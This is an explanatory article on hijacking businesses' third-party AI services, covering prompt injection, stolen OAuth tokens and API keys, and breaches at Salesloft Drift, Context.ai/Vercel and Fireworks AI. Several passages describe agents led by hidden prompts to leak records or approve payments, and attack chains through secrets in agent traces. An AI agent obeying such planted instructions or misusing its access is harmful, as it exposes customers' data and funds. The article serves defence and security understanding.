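# Hijacking of third-party AI services used by businesses

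## What it means to hijack an AI service

Many businesses pay an outside company, the AI vendor, for a language model, a finished tool or the machines that run them. They then connect the service to their own email, customer records, code or cloud accounts. Hijacking an AI service means controlling or using its model, access, software or connections for the attacker's purposes. The service may keep working normally, and the business may learn of the hijacking only from a bill or from stolen data that turns up elsewhere.

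### The parts of an AI service

An online shop might have a support assistant on its website that answers shoppers' questions, reads customer records to find their orders, and sends email about deliveries and refunds. This assistant is an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools as well as producing text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *AI threat glossary* calls simpler assistants "read-only" because they only generate text. The shop wrote almost none of this software itself and is a customer of several vendors.

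Suppose a shopper asks about a late parcel. The assistant's program adds the question to the shop's standing instructions, on matters such as tone and refund policy, and sends the whole text to an AI gateway, which is software that sits between a company's programs and several model vendors. The gateway passes each request to a vendor and often holds the API keys for all of them. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to use a service, and the vendor bills the key's owner for all use of it, by anyone. *Threats to AI infrastructure*, a guide from the security firm Red Canary, recommends gateway software such as LiteLLM because security staff can create keys and monitor prompts in one place, though an intruder would also find the keys there.

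The gateway forwards the text to the model, which runs on the vendor's machines or on those of an inference provider, a company that runs models for other companies. Because the model cannot open the shop's database itself, it returns a short text that names a tool and an order number. The assistant's program then does the lookup through an integration, a standing connection that lets an AI service read from or act in another system. The integration is often an MCP server, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools and data to agents. It presents its own secret, usually an OAuth token that an administrator approved once, when the shop set up the assistant.

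The gateway then passes the order record back to the model, which drafts a reply and uses another tool call to send the email. One question about a parcel has led to at least two paid requests to the model and used two business systems. It may also have left copies of the conversation in several companies' logs.

| Part | Who usually owns or runs it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window and assistant program | The assistant's vendor; the shop writes the instructions | The shop, by subscription |
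| AI gateway | The shop, or a vendor on its behalf | The shop |
| Model | The model vendor | The shop, according to use |
| Machines that run the model | The model vendor, a cloud company or an inference provider | The vendor at first, then the shop through its usage bill |
| Integrations and their secrets | The shop grants them; the assistant's vendor often stores them | The shop, usually within the subscription |
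| Customer records and email | The shop, often in accounts it rents from other software companies | The shop |

Arrangements vary, but the shop pays for nearly everything while running very little of it. A vendor's computers may store a working credential that gives access to the shop's customer records.

### What an attacker can take

A model comes with valuables attached. nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, counts among them the secrets in a model's prompts and training data, the interfaces it can call, the structure of the model and the computing power that runs it. For a business that rents its AI, it helps to sort hijackings by what the attacker ends up with. In the shop's case that could be:

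- The service's connections. A thief who copies the assistant's token can read the customer records directly.
- The paid use of its model. With the shop's API key, a stranger can send any requests at all, and the shop gets the bill.
- The software in the path. A tampered version of the gateway, or of a package inside it, can copy every request and key that passes through.
- The model itself. An attacker replaces or retrains it, so that the shop's requests go to a model it never chose.
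- The model's behaviour. A shopper's message contains text that leads the assistant to look up somebody else's order and email it out.

Hijacking is an outcome, and prompt injection is one of several techniques that can produce it. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Other techniques can hijack a service without the model following the attacker's words.

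*AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (2025), a blog post, argued for a term that names the outcome. It said "prompt injection" suggests that bad input has contaminated a model that otherwise works properly, which encourages people to wait for a filter that blocks the input. It proposed "AI hijacking" to emphasize an attacker's use of the AI's access and tools, which is what the owner wants to avoid. The post mainly discussed agents that attackers steer towards new goals. The definition here is wider because an attacker with a stolen API key can use a model that is working exactly as its vendor intended.

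### Competing uses of the term

"Model hijacking" has no settled meaning. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) uses the term for tampering with training data so that a model learns a hidden second task while still doing its original one. The model's owner then pays to host the attacker's application, and may be blamed if that application is illegal.

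Red Canary's guide uses "model hijacking" differently, to mean hijacking by malicious prompts that agents come across in normal operation, for instance while reading documentation or bug reports. The firm covers stolen model access on a separate page, *Cloud service hijacking*, along with the abuse of rented text-message and email services for spam. Straiker's *Model hijacking*, a glossary entry from a seller of AI security products, applies the term to nearly all of these threats, including stolen cloud credentials, poisoned training data, agents misled by hidden instructions, and manipulation of a model's step-by-step reasoning to get past its safety filters.

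Sources also define "agent hijacking" differently. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that the agent reads during a task. Prefactor's *Agent Hijacking*, another vendor's glossary entry, defines it as the takeover of an active agent session, for example by stealing the session's token or intercepting its MCP traffic. The two definitions call for quite different defences. If the shop's assistant ignored all such hidden instructions, it would be safe from agent hijacking as NIST defines it, but an attacker could still take over its session with a stolen token.

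Techopedia uses "AI jacking" for a weakness that the company Legit Security found on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When an account there changed its name, anyone could register the old name and take the original publisher's place. "LLMjacking" is the most consistently used of these terms. Sysdig, the security firm that coined it, defines it as unauthorised use of cloud-hosted language models through compromised credentials, programming interfaces or exposed endpoints, and most writers use a similar definition.

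Real attacks may combine several techniques, and a broad definition of hijacking has the advantage of covering the whole attack. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, describes a hypothetical company whose agent handles purchasing. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, and then sends the agent carefully worded requests that lead it to change contracts and approve payments. The company has suffered one hijacking, but *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of risks from the software-security non-profit OWASP, would spread it over at least three entries. The list keeps "Agent Goal Hijack" for hidden prompts and has separate entries for the abuse of identities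 and for compromised suppliers, which suits an engineer who has to decide which flaw to fix.

The broad sense includes some borderline cases. Suppose an attacker steals the assistant's token from its vendor, goes straight to the shop's database and copies the customer records, without the model ever running. This counts as hijacking here because the token existed only to serve the assistant, carried the assistant's permissions, and made the thief look like the assistant in the database's logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat such theft as a risk of agents in particular, warning that an intruder with an agent's credentials can perform sensitive operations while bypassing the agent's behavioural guardrails. The shop's rules about what the assistant must refuse can't stop someone who doesn't go through the assistant. Still, this definition is a choice. One could fairly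 call the example a data theft that happened to pass through an AI company, and a reader who prefers to reserve "AI hijacking" for cases that involve a model would count fewer incidents.

### A new name for old attacks?

The borderline case raises a more general objection, that hijacking an AI service is just account theft or supply-chain compromise under a new name. Some companies that sell protection against it agree. Auth0, which makes login software, calls LLMjacking "just a different spin on a familiar attack", because criminals were looking for cloud access keys long before language models were worth stealing.

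Researchers draw similar parallels for tampered software. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) pairs each AI weakness with an older one from web security. In its example of a supply-chain attack, which closely resembles the online shop case, an attacker compromises the outside script that a retailer uses to embed a third-party chatbot in its website. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likens malicious updates to agent software to the SolarWinds and XZ Utils cases, in which attackers planted code in widely used programs unrelated to AI. NIST describes even the hiding of instructions in data as the latest version of "an age-old computer security problem". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks because they consider AI systems "fundamentally IT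 systems".

Much of this is correct. A stolen API key works like a stolen password, and the protections Red Canary recommends, such as short-lived keys, minimal permissions and close monitoring, predate AI services. But according to the same government guidance, the autonomy of agents can amplify conventional risks, and there are fairly specific reasons to think so.

One difference is the breadth of access. A program that prints shipping labels needs only the addresses on today's orders, but a support assistant has to answer whatever any shopper asks, so the easiest setup lets it read every record at any time. The guidance gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also describes a hypothetical support agent, much like the shop's, to which an organisation adds an outside scheduling component without properly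 reviewing its permissions. An attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions through approvals that the system stored at start-up, and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Red Canary describes an actual demonstration of the same fault, an attack through an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub, which worked because a single token gave access to private code repositories as well as public ones. Ordinary business software also gets excessive permissions, so this difference is one of degree.

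Conversation logs are more valuable to thieves than most records of software use because they can contain credentials. A shopper who cannot log in may type a password into the chat, and an employee testing the assistant may paste in an API key. Agent systems store prompts, internal documents and the keys to connected tools together, which makes them attractive targets, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. Red Canary notes that many coding agents also keep their prompt history in ordinary files on the developer's machine. A thief who reads such a log may gain access to systems that the AI service never connected to.

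Thieves have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and Sysdig chose the word LLMjacking for its likeness to "cryptojacking". Thieves can resell stolen model access directly, so even a small firm with no valuable data is worth robbing. Techzine describes a campaign that resold access at 40 to 60 per cent below the retail price, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports underground markets for the credentials. According to Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, Google and its incident-response firm Mandiant have seen fraudulent charges pass $100,000 in a single day. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, puts the worst losses at about a million dollars. Business Standard (2026) observes that because vendors charge by use, a compromised account costs its owner money even if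 the attacker takes no sensitive information.

The last difference, control through plain language, is probably the most fundamental. To misuse an ordinary program, an attacker generally has to find a flaw and write an exploit for it. With an agent, a few sentences placed where it will read them may be enough, and the agent works out the steps. Red Canary notes that the same malicious prompt can trigger different actions depending on which tools are available, which makes the attack hard to recognise from its traces. Checks on software packages help less than they used to, because a file can match its published fingerprint and still contain harmful instructions in English. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* makes this point about "skills", the add-ons that agents install from shared registries.

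NIST would reply that this is old too, and its origins are. In the 1990s, attackers found that text typed into a web form could run as a command in the database behind it, a flaw known as SQL injection. Programmers now prevent it with libraries that separate commands from data. *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* says the comparison with SQL injection gave security staff experience they could apply, but argues that contaminated input is only part of the problem. It argues that an AI model does not inherently follow instructions, and will pursue its owner's goals, an attacker's goals or its own equally readily.

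## Stolen tokens that connect AI tools to company systems

An AI tool that works with a company's email or customer records needs access even when no user is present. It usually gets this through OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator approve the tool once and gives it tokens to use from then on. Intruders stole such tokens from the sales-software company Salesloft in 2025 and the AI company Context.ai in 2026, then used them to enter other companies' accounts.

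### How OAuth grants access

Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's data usually asked for that person's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the drawbacks. The application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and got far more access than it needed. The owner could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also revoked every other application's access. OAuth instead gives each application its own credentials.

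For the online shop, connecting the support assistant to the customer records would go roughly like this:

1. The shop's administrator presses "connect" in the assistant's settings. The assistant's program sends the administrator's browser to the login page of the company that stores the records, along with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these permissions scopes.
2. The administrator logs in there with a password and, if the account requires it, a second factor such as a code from a phone. A consent page shows the scopes, and the administrator approves or refuses.
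3. After approval, the browser returns to the assistant's program with a short-lived code. The program exchanges the code, usually together with a secret that identifies the program itself, for an access token and often a refresh token.
4. The program attaches the access token to each request for records. The records system checks that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the request.
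5. When the access token expires, the program sends the refresh token to the login server and gets a new access token. Nobody has to log in again.

A token's scopes can be narrow. In Google's example, a token for its calendar service does not give access to the user's contacts. Google advises developers to request each permission only when a feature needs it.

Access tokens typically last about an hour. The sample token in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) expires after 3,600 seconds. Refresh tokens can last much longer. According to *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a guide to Google's documentation by the software company Unified.to, a Google refresh token can stop working after six months of inactivity. A tool in daily use would never reach that limit.

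### Why a stolen token is enough

Access tokens are commonly bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Jones and Hardt specify that the holder does not have to prove that they also have a key. Hardt also acknowledges that the OAuth standard gives the records system no way to check whether the application presenting an access token is the one that received it. The records system therefore treats a thief who presents the token as the application, with all the permissions that the administrator approved.

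Refresh tokens have somewhat better protection. The standard requires the login server to remember which application received each refresh token, and to check this whenever it can identify the application. A thief who has only the refresh token may fail that check. But the AI vendor has to keep both the refresh tokens and the application's own secret where its program can use them, so an intruder who gets far enough into the vendor's systems may be able to take both. (Vendors can also bind tokens to a particular device or service, one of the defences in the section on AI vendors.)

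People who suspect a break-in usually change their password, but this may not disable a stolen OAuth token. OAuth deliberately separated an application's access from the owner's password, and Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a security company's analysis of the Context.ai case, lists surviving a password change among the general properties of OAuth access. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes an exception: a new password cancels both access and refresh tokens for applications that can read the user's mail, apart from scripts built on one of Google's own tools. A token that covers only the calendar keeps working, according to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, a support note from a company whose software connects to such accounts. To be sure a stolen token no longer works, the owner has to revoke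 the application's access.

A second login factor doesn't help much either, because it protects the login in step 2, and the thief uses the stolen token after that. Obsidian Security (2026), which sells protection for business software, points out that the attackers in the Salesloft case didn't crack a password or bypass a second factor.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by Salesloft, that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, the service where they kept sales records and support cases, and some also connected it to email.

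The intrusion began months before any customer records were stolen. Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and published the findings on its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code. They downloaded material, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are automated jobs. They then entered Drift's environment on the cloud platform Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

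This account, from early September, had gaps. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into GitHub, or how they got from there to the cloud environment. Mandiant's final summary, accurate as of 30 September, fills some of these gaps. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September and says the attackers used Salesloft's GitHub personal access tokens, secrets that let a program act as a GitHub user, to explore and to look for more secrets. They also copied code and the secrets in environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it runs. It seems likely that one of those secrets gave the attackers access to the cloud environment, but Mandiant doesn't say so, and it doesn't explain how they got the GitHub tokens.

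Once the attackers had the customers' tokens, they no longer needed Drift. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the advisory from Google and Mandiant, dates the thefts from Salesforce from 8 August to at least 18 August. Tyler McLellan, one of its authors, told CyberScoop (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*) that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers used a Python program to automate copying data from each target.

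Estimates of the number of victims vary because sources counted different things. Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Record named Cloudflare, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks among the victims, and at least the last two sell security products. The figure of 700 is probably best read as the number of companies that had to check whether they were affected.

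One victim, Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, published an almost minute-by-minute account of what it found (Cloudflare, 2025). It used Salesforce to handle support cases and Drift to let visitors contact it. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August, using the Drift integration's credential, and listed the kinds of data the account held. Over the next two days they counted accounts and users, studied how support staff handled cases, and looked up how many requests the system allowed. They were then inactive for almost 48 hours before returning on 16 August to count the cases.

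The next day at 11:11 UTC, the attackers logged in from a different internet address and started a bulk export. In a little over three minutes they stole the text of the support cases, but no attachments. They deleted the export job soon afterwards, but Cloudflare's staff later reconstructed it from other logs. Cloudflare noticed nothing at the time and learned of the breach on 23 August, eleven days after the first login, when Salesforce and Salesloft told it.

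Larsen and colleagues judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After copying the records, the attackers searched them for AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases can contain such secrets, as chat logs can. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in its stolen support cases. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Mandiant had not yet seen further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations when McLellan spoke to CyberScoop in late August.

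The attackers seem to have tested credentials during the campaign. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, they tried an API token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but it was invalid. Cloudflare could not determine where the token came from, but suggested that it may have come from another Drift user's records.

The thefts left signs in the logs that a customer could have spotted if it knew which internet addresses to expect and was monitoring its integrations as well as its staff. Obsidian Security argues that the traffic looked to Salesforce like Drift's ordinary work, and its identity and permissions did match Drift's, but it came from the wrong addresses. Salesloft explained afterwards that genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses, and told integration partners to treat a successful connection from anywhere else as suspect.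 Many of the attackers' connections came through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, which a sales chatbot has little reason to use.

On 9 August the attackers used stolen tokens from an integration called Drift Email to read mail in Google Workspace, Google's office service for businesses. Larsen and colleagues describe the number of accounts accessed as very small. The attackers could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift.

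Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August, which ended the thefts from Salesforce. Salesloft at first said that customers without the Salesforce integration were unaffected, but Google discovered the mailbox access and on 28 August advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google also revoked the Drift Email tokens and switched off the connection between Workspace and Drift.

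Salesloft's first notice asked administrators to log in to Salesforce again and reconnect Drift. Since Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, anyone who did so promptly may have issued new tokens to a system that still had an intruder in it. On 5 September Salesloft took Drift offline. It replaced the keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own API keys had to revoke those themselves. The chat agent came back on 16 September, and its integrations returned gradually after that.

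### Context.ai and Vercel, April 2026

The attack on Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, started with a product it had never bought. In June 2025 Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a workspace in which agents built presentations, documents and spreadsheets for individual users. The agents could also act in a user's other applications through another outside service. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai reported this in its *Security Update* (2026), adding that Vercel's settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's Google Workspace.

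The attack probably began in February 2026, when malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that the security firm Hudson Rock found data from that computer among data stolen by Lumma, a program that steals saved passwords and other login data. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox. The stolen data included logins for Google Workspace and for several of the tools Context.ai used to run its service. Context.ai's statement of 19 April begins with the March intrusion into its AWS environment, so the evidence linking the infection to that intrusion comes largely from Hudson Rock.

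Context.ai detected and stopped the March intrusion. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the whole environment along with the consumer product. It did not realise that the attacker had probably already copied its users' OAuth tokens. The copied tokens still worked after the shutdown, and the attacker used one to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.

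According to Vercel's bulletin on the incident (Vercel, 2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Workspace account, used it to get into the same person's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Neither Vercel nor its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, specified how access to the employee's mailbox and documents led to a login on the company's own platform. Trend Micro mentions three possibilities: a shared login system, credentials found in email or files, or another connected tool.

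Once inside, the attacker went through customers' environment variables. A business that hosts its website with Vercel stores the site's secrets in these variables, such as the password for its database or the key for its AI model. Trend Micro estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 of them. At the time, customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", after which nobody could read its value back, but variables were unmarked by default. According to Rauch, Vercel encrypted all variables in storage, but its systems could decrypt the unmarked ones, and so could an intruder with enough internal access.

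The number of customers who lost secrets is not public. Vercel first identified "a limited subset", then found a small number of further accounts after widening its search. That search also found a few other customer accounts with signs of compromise that did not seem to come from this incident or from Vercel's systems. Working with GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel confirmed that the attacker had not tampered with its published software packages. Such tampering would have spread the damage much further. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October 2026, almost six months after disclosing it.

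Trend Micro originally dated the first compromise to June 2024, which would have given the attacker 22 months of access. On 21 April it corrected the date to February 2026, reducing the period to about two months, and withdrew its suggestion that secrets across the whole platform had been exposed. Articles that repeated the first version may still give the longer figure.

Some of the stolen secrets may have been circulating before Vercel disclosed the breach. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, about a leaked API key that he said existed only in Vercel. Trend Micro cautions that this is a single public report, and it does not show that Vercel knew of the breach by then. But it suggests that customers can learn of a leak from a model vendor before the hosting company notifies them.

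Two other claims about the attackers have weaker support. Someone using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters offered Vercel data for sale, but the group denied involvement. Rauch said he strongly suspected that AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, citing their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems. Skilled attackers with good scripts can also move fast, and neither Rauch nor Vercel has published evidence showing which explanation is right.

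### How the two cases differ

| | Salesloft Drift | Context.ai and Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the access | Administrators at the customer companies | At least one Vercel employee, using a work account |
| What the tokens opened | Salesforce records and, in a few cases, connected mailboxes | The employee's Google Workspace account |
| How long it went unnoticed | Almost five months at Salesloft; 11 days at Cloudflare, and 19 days for the mailboxes | Context.ai missed the token theft in March and learned of it in April |
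| What ended it | Mass revocation of tokens on 20 August 2025, then the shutdown of Drift | Vercel's response in April 2026; no published date for the end of the token |

Administrators at Drift's customers had chosen the product and could find the connection in their settings. Vercel, by contrast, had no contract with Context.ai, so a list of its approved vendors would not have included the company whose breach let the attacker in. Context.ai's *Security Update* puts some of the responsibility on Vercel's settings. Context.ai has an interest in doing so, but administrators can often restrict which outside applications employees may connect, as discussed in the section on what customers can do.

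The breadth of a grant is also a poor guide to the damage. Each Drift token gave access to one customer's data, within the limits of its integration, but Salesloft stored tokens for hundreds of customers in one place. The Vercel employee's grant covered only that person's account, but it exposed other companies because of where the person worked. In both incidents, the attackers looked for more secrets, in support cases at Drift's customers and in environment variables at Vercel. The businesses that owned those secrets may never have used Drift or Context.ai. Companies that host AI models hold the same kind of secrets, and a separate section covers breaches at those companies.

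Neither vendor understood at first how much it had lost. Salesloft told customers who didn't use the Salesforce integration that they were safe, and Context.ai notified only one customer in March. A cautious business that receives such a notice would revoke every credential the vendor holds for it, even if the notice names only one integration.

The stolen tokens let the attackers query Salesforce and Google directly, so neither attack needed to deceive a model. No published account of either case describes a malicious prompt. An ordinary calendar or marketing tool with the same permissions would have been just as useful to the attackers. AI matters here mainly because it gives people a reason to grant broad permissions.

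## Breaches at companies that host models for others

An inference provider can hold secrets and data for thousands of customers. Intruders broke into one such company, Fireworks AI, twice in October 2026. Uber, Notion and Cursor each traced a data loss to Fireworks. Cursor's loss also led to a tampered coding tool, which up to 5,000 developers may have downloaded.

### What an inference provider holds

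A provider that only answers requests needs to keep very little data, because it can discard each request and reply once the reply is sent. Vendors call this zero data retention. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, says that Fireworks' inference service works this way by default. But customers also pay providers to test and train models, and that work involves files that stay on the provider's machines.

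Suppose the online shop wants a cheaper model for its support assistant. It picks an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and rents an inference provider's machines to train it further on the shop's own conversations. The provider might then hold:

- Stored secrets. The shop tests the new model with evaluation jobs, which put set questions to it and score the answers. If another vendor's model does the scoring, the job needs an API key for that vendor, and the shop saves the key in the job's environment variables.
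- Evaluation and training data. These are mostly old support conversations, with shoppers' names, addresses and complaints.
- Records of agent sessions, known as traces. A trace lists what the agent read, which tools it used and what came back. Developers train models on traces because they show how a whole task went.
- Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The shop has paid for the retrained version, and nobody else has a copy.
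- Keys to the shop's own storage. The shop may prefer to leave its data in its own cloud account and give the provider a key to one storage area, called a bucket.

In the Fireworks case, attackers got something of every kind on this list, either from Fireworks or from its customers' storage.

Companies that only test models can hold many of the same secrets. In May 2026 hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells tools for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. SecurityWeek reports that the account probably gave them access to the API keys that Braintrust's customers use to reach AI models. Braintrust discovered the breach on 4 May and emailed customers the next day.

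### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks sells access to open-weight models and has more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's review of the public statements, Fireworks said in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables contained API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic.

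The second intrusion came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines and had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder used that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran what Fireworks called "an unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Like Vercel, Fireworks' customers could lose data through a company they had no dealings with.

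On 9 November Fireworks published wider findings from an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists billing information, invoices and payment history among the stolen material. The intruders also reached secrets, datasets and "incomplete models" in a smaller set of accounts. "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or partial copies of finished ones. A Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), says the second intrusion involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, but the figure comes from one unnamed person.

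Fireworks said it had found no impact on three of its products, including the inference service, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). It also said that it doesn't store payment card numbers. If the inference service kept no prompts or answers, intruders would have found little there to copy. But files that customers had uploaded for testing and training were stored, so intruders could have copied those.

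The table lists Fireworks' dates beside those of its customers. The customers' dates come from Notion (2026), Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* and David, who cites Uber's notice to Iowa's attorney general.

| Date (2026) | Event | Company that reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks finds misuse of its internal credentials and starts containment | Fireworks |
| 7 October | An intruder uses compromised credentials to access Uber's data | Uber |
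| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first bulletin | Fireworks |
| 9 October | Uber hears from its provider and cuts the data connections | Uber |
| 23 October | A cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines has a security incident | Fireworks |
| 24 October | An intruder goes through that company to Fireworks' development machines | Fireworks |
| 29 October | Cursor's marketplace serves a tampered extension for about 11 hours | Cursor |
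| 1 November | Cursor blocks the last attacker activity it has seen | Cursor |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of its data | Notion |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that customer data may be involved | Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks publishes its wider findings; Notion contacts affected customers | Fireworks, Notion |
| 10 November | Uber files notices with state attorneys general | Uber |
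| 13 November | Cursor publishes its account of the attack | Cursor |

The intruder read Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse. If both companies' dates are right, at least one stolen credential still worked after containment had begun.

### Uber: driver records

Hackers stole Uber drivers' personal details and driving licence information. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) cites a California notice in which Uber blamed compromised credentials at a service provider. Uber has since confirmed that the provider was Fireworks, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026).

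David explains that Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks, and that the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read the data there. Uber's alerts never went off. A likely reason is that the activity looked like a known vendor opening files it had permission to open, much as the thieves in the Salesloft case looked like Drift.

Bureau of AI gives a different location for the data, saying the credentials opened Uber's account with the provider. The difference affects who could have prevented the theft. If the data was in an environment that Uber had built, Uber could have limited which networks the credentials worked from. Storage in Uber's environment would also help explain how Fireworks could report no evidence of access to datasets on the same day that Uber learned of its loss, since the bulletin may have covered only data stored at Fireworks. David's version is probably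 more reliable because he cites the Iowa filing directly.

Early reports greatly understated the number of victims. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026) added up the counts from Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina and got 7,870 people. Three days later the figure was over 149,000, according to Lilly's *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (2026). Some articles still give the lower number, which covered only three states.

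Uber said in mid-November that it had found no misuse of the data and offered the drivers free credit monitoring. That is fairly weak reassurance after five weeks, because the records stay useful to a fraudster for years. Unlike a stolen API key, which a company can cancel in minutes, the details on a driver's licence are hard to change.

### Notion: chat transcripts

Notion makes document and note-taking software with a built-in AI assistant. It used Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its product and to sort chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The stolen transcripts came from the Insights work.

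Notion learned the extent of its loss in stages. On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks reported that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that real customer data might be involved, and on 8 November it supplied the final set of affected data. Notion contacted the affected customers the next day.

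The breach affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas where a team keeps its documents. For the vast majority of those, the transcripts had no labels showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also left out the results of tool calls. In the online shop's case, a thief would be able to read the shopper's question about a parcel but not the order record the assistant looked up.

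These omissions reduce the harm, but an unlabelled chat can still contain the name of a company or client, and the assistant's reply may repeat what a tool returned. Notion therefore advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into the chat.

Notion's case is the least like a hijacking of the three. The intruders copied records of chats with an AI service, but Notion has not reported that they used the service's model or connections. An API key in one of those chats could have let them do more, as Cursor found.

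### Cursor: from reading records to changing software

Cursor makes a code editor in which AI agents write and change programs. It had given Fireworks a key to one of its storage buckets so that the two companies could share data. The key could read files but not alter them. Cursor describes how an attacker got from that key to a tampered extension, an add-on that users install in the editor:

1. The attacker obtained the key, which Cursor says Fireworks exposed, and copied data from the bucket.
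2. The data included traces of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor had permission to train models on them.
3. A few of the traces contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these to get into some of the online software services that Cursor itself uses.
4. In those services the attacker found archived source code, support emails, summaries of some agent conversations, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
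5. With another stolen credential, taken from data in an internal system, the attacker put tampered copies of an extension in the store from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions to users.

The read-only restriction prevented the attacker from changing anything in the bucket. But each credential inside the files had its own permissions, which the restriction didn't affect. The credential in step 5 evidently allowed someone to replace software that other people would install.

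Secrets get into traces through ordinary work. A developer may ask an agent why a program can't connect to its database, and the agent will probably open the settings file, where the password is. The trace then records the file's contents along with everything else the agent saw. Companies try to remove secrets before they store or share traces, but automatic tools mostly look for familiar formats and can miss a secret in an unusual one. A trace may also pass through several companies, as these did, so a secret can end up several companies away from the system it opens.

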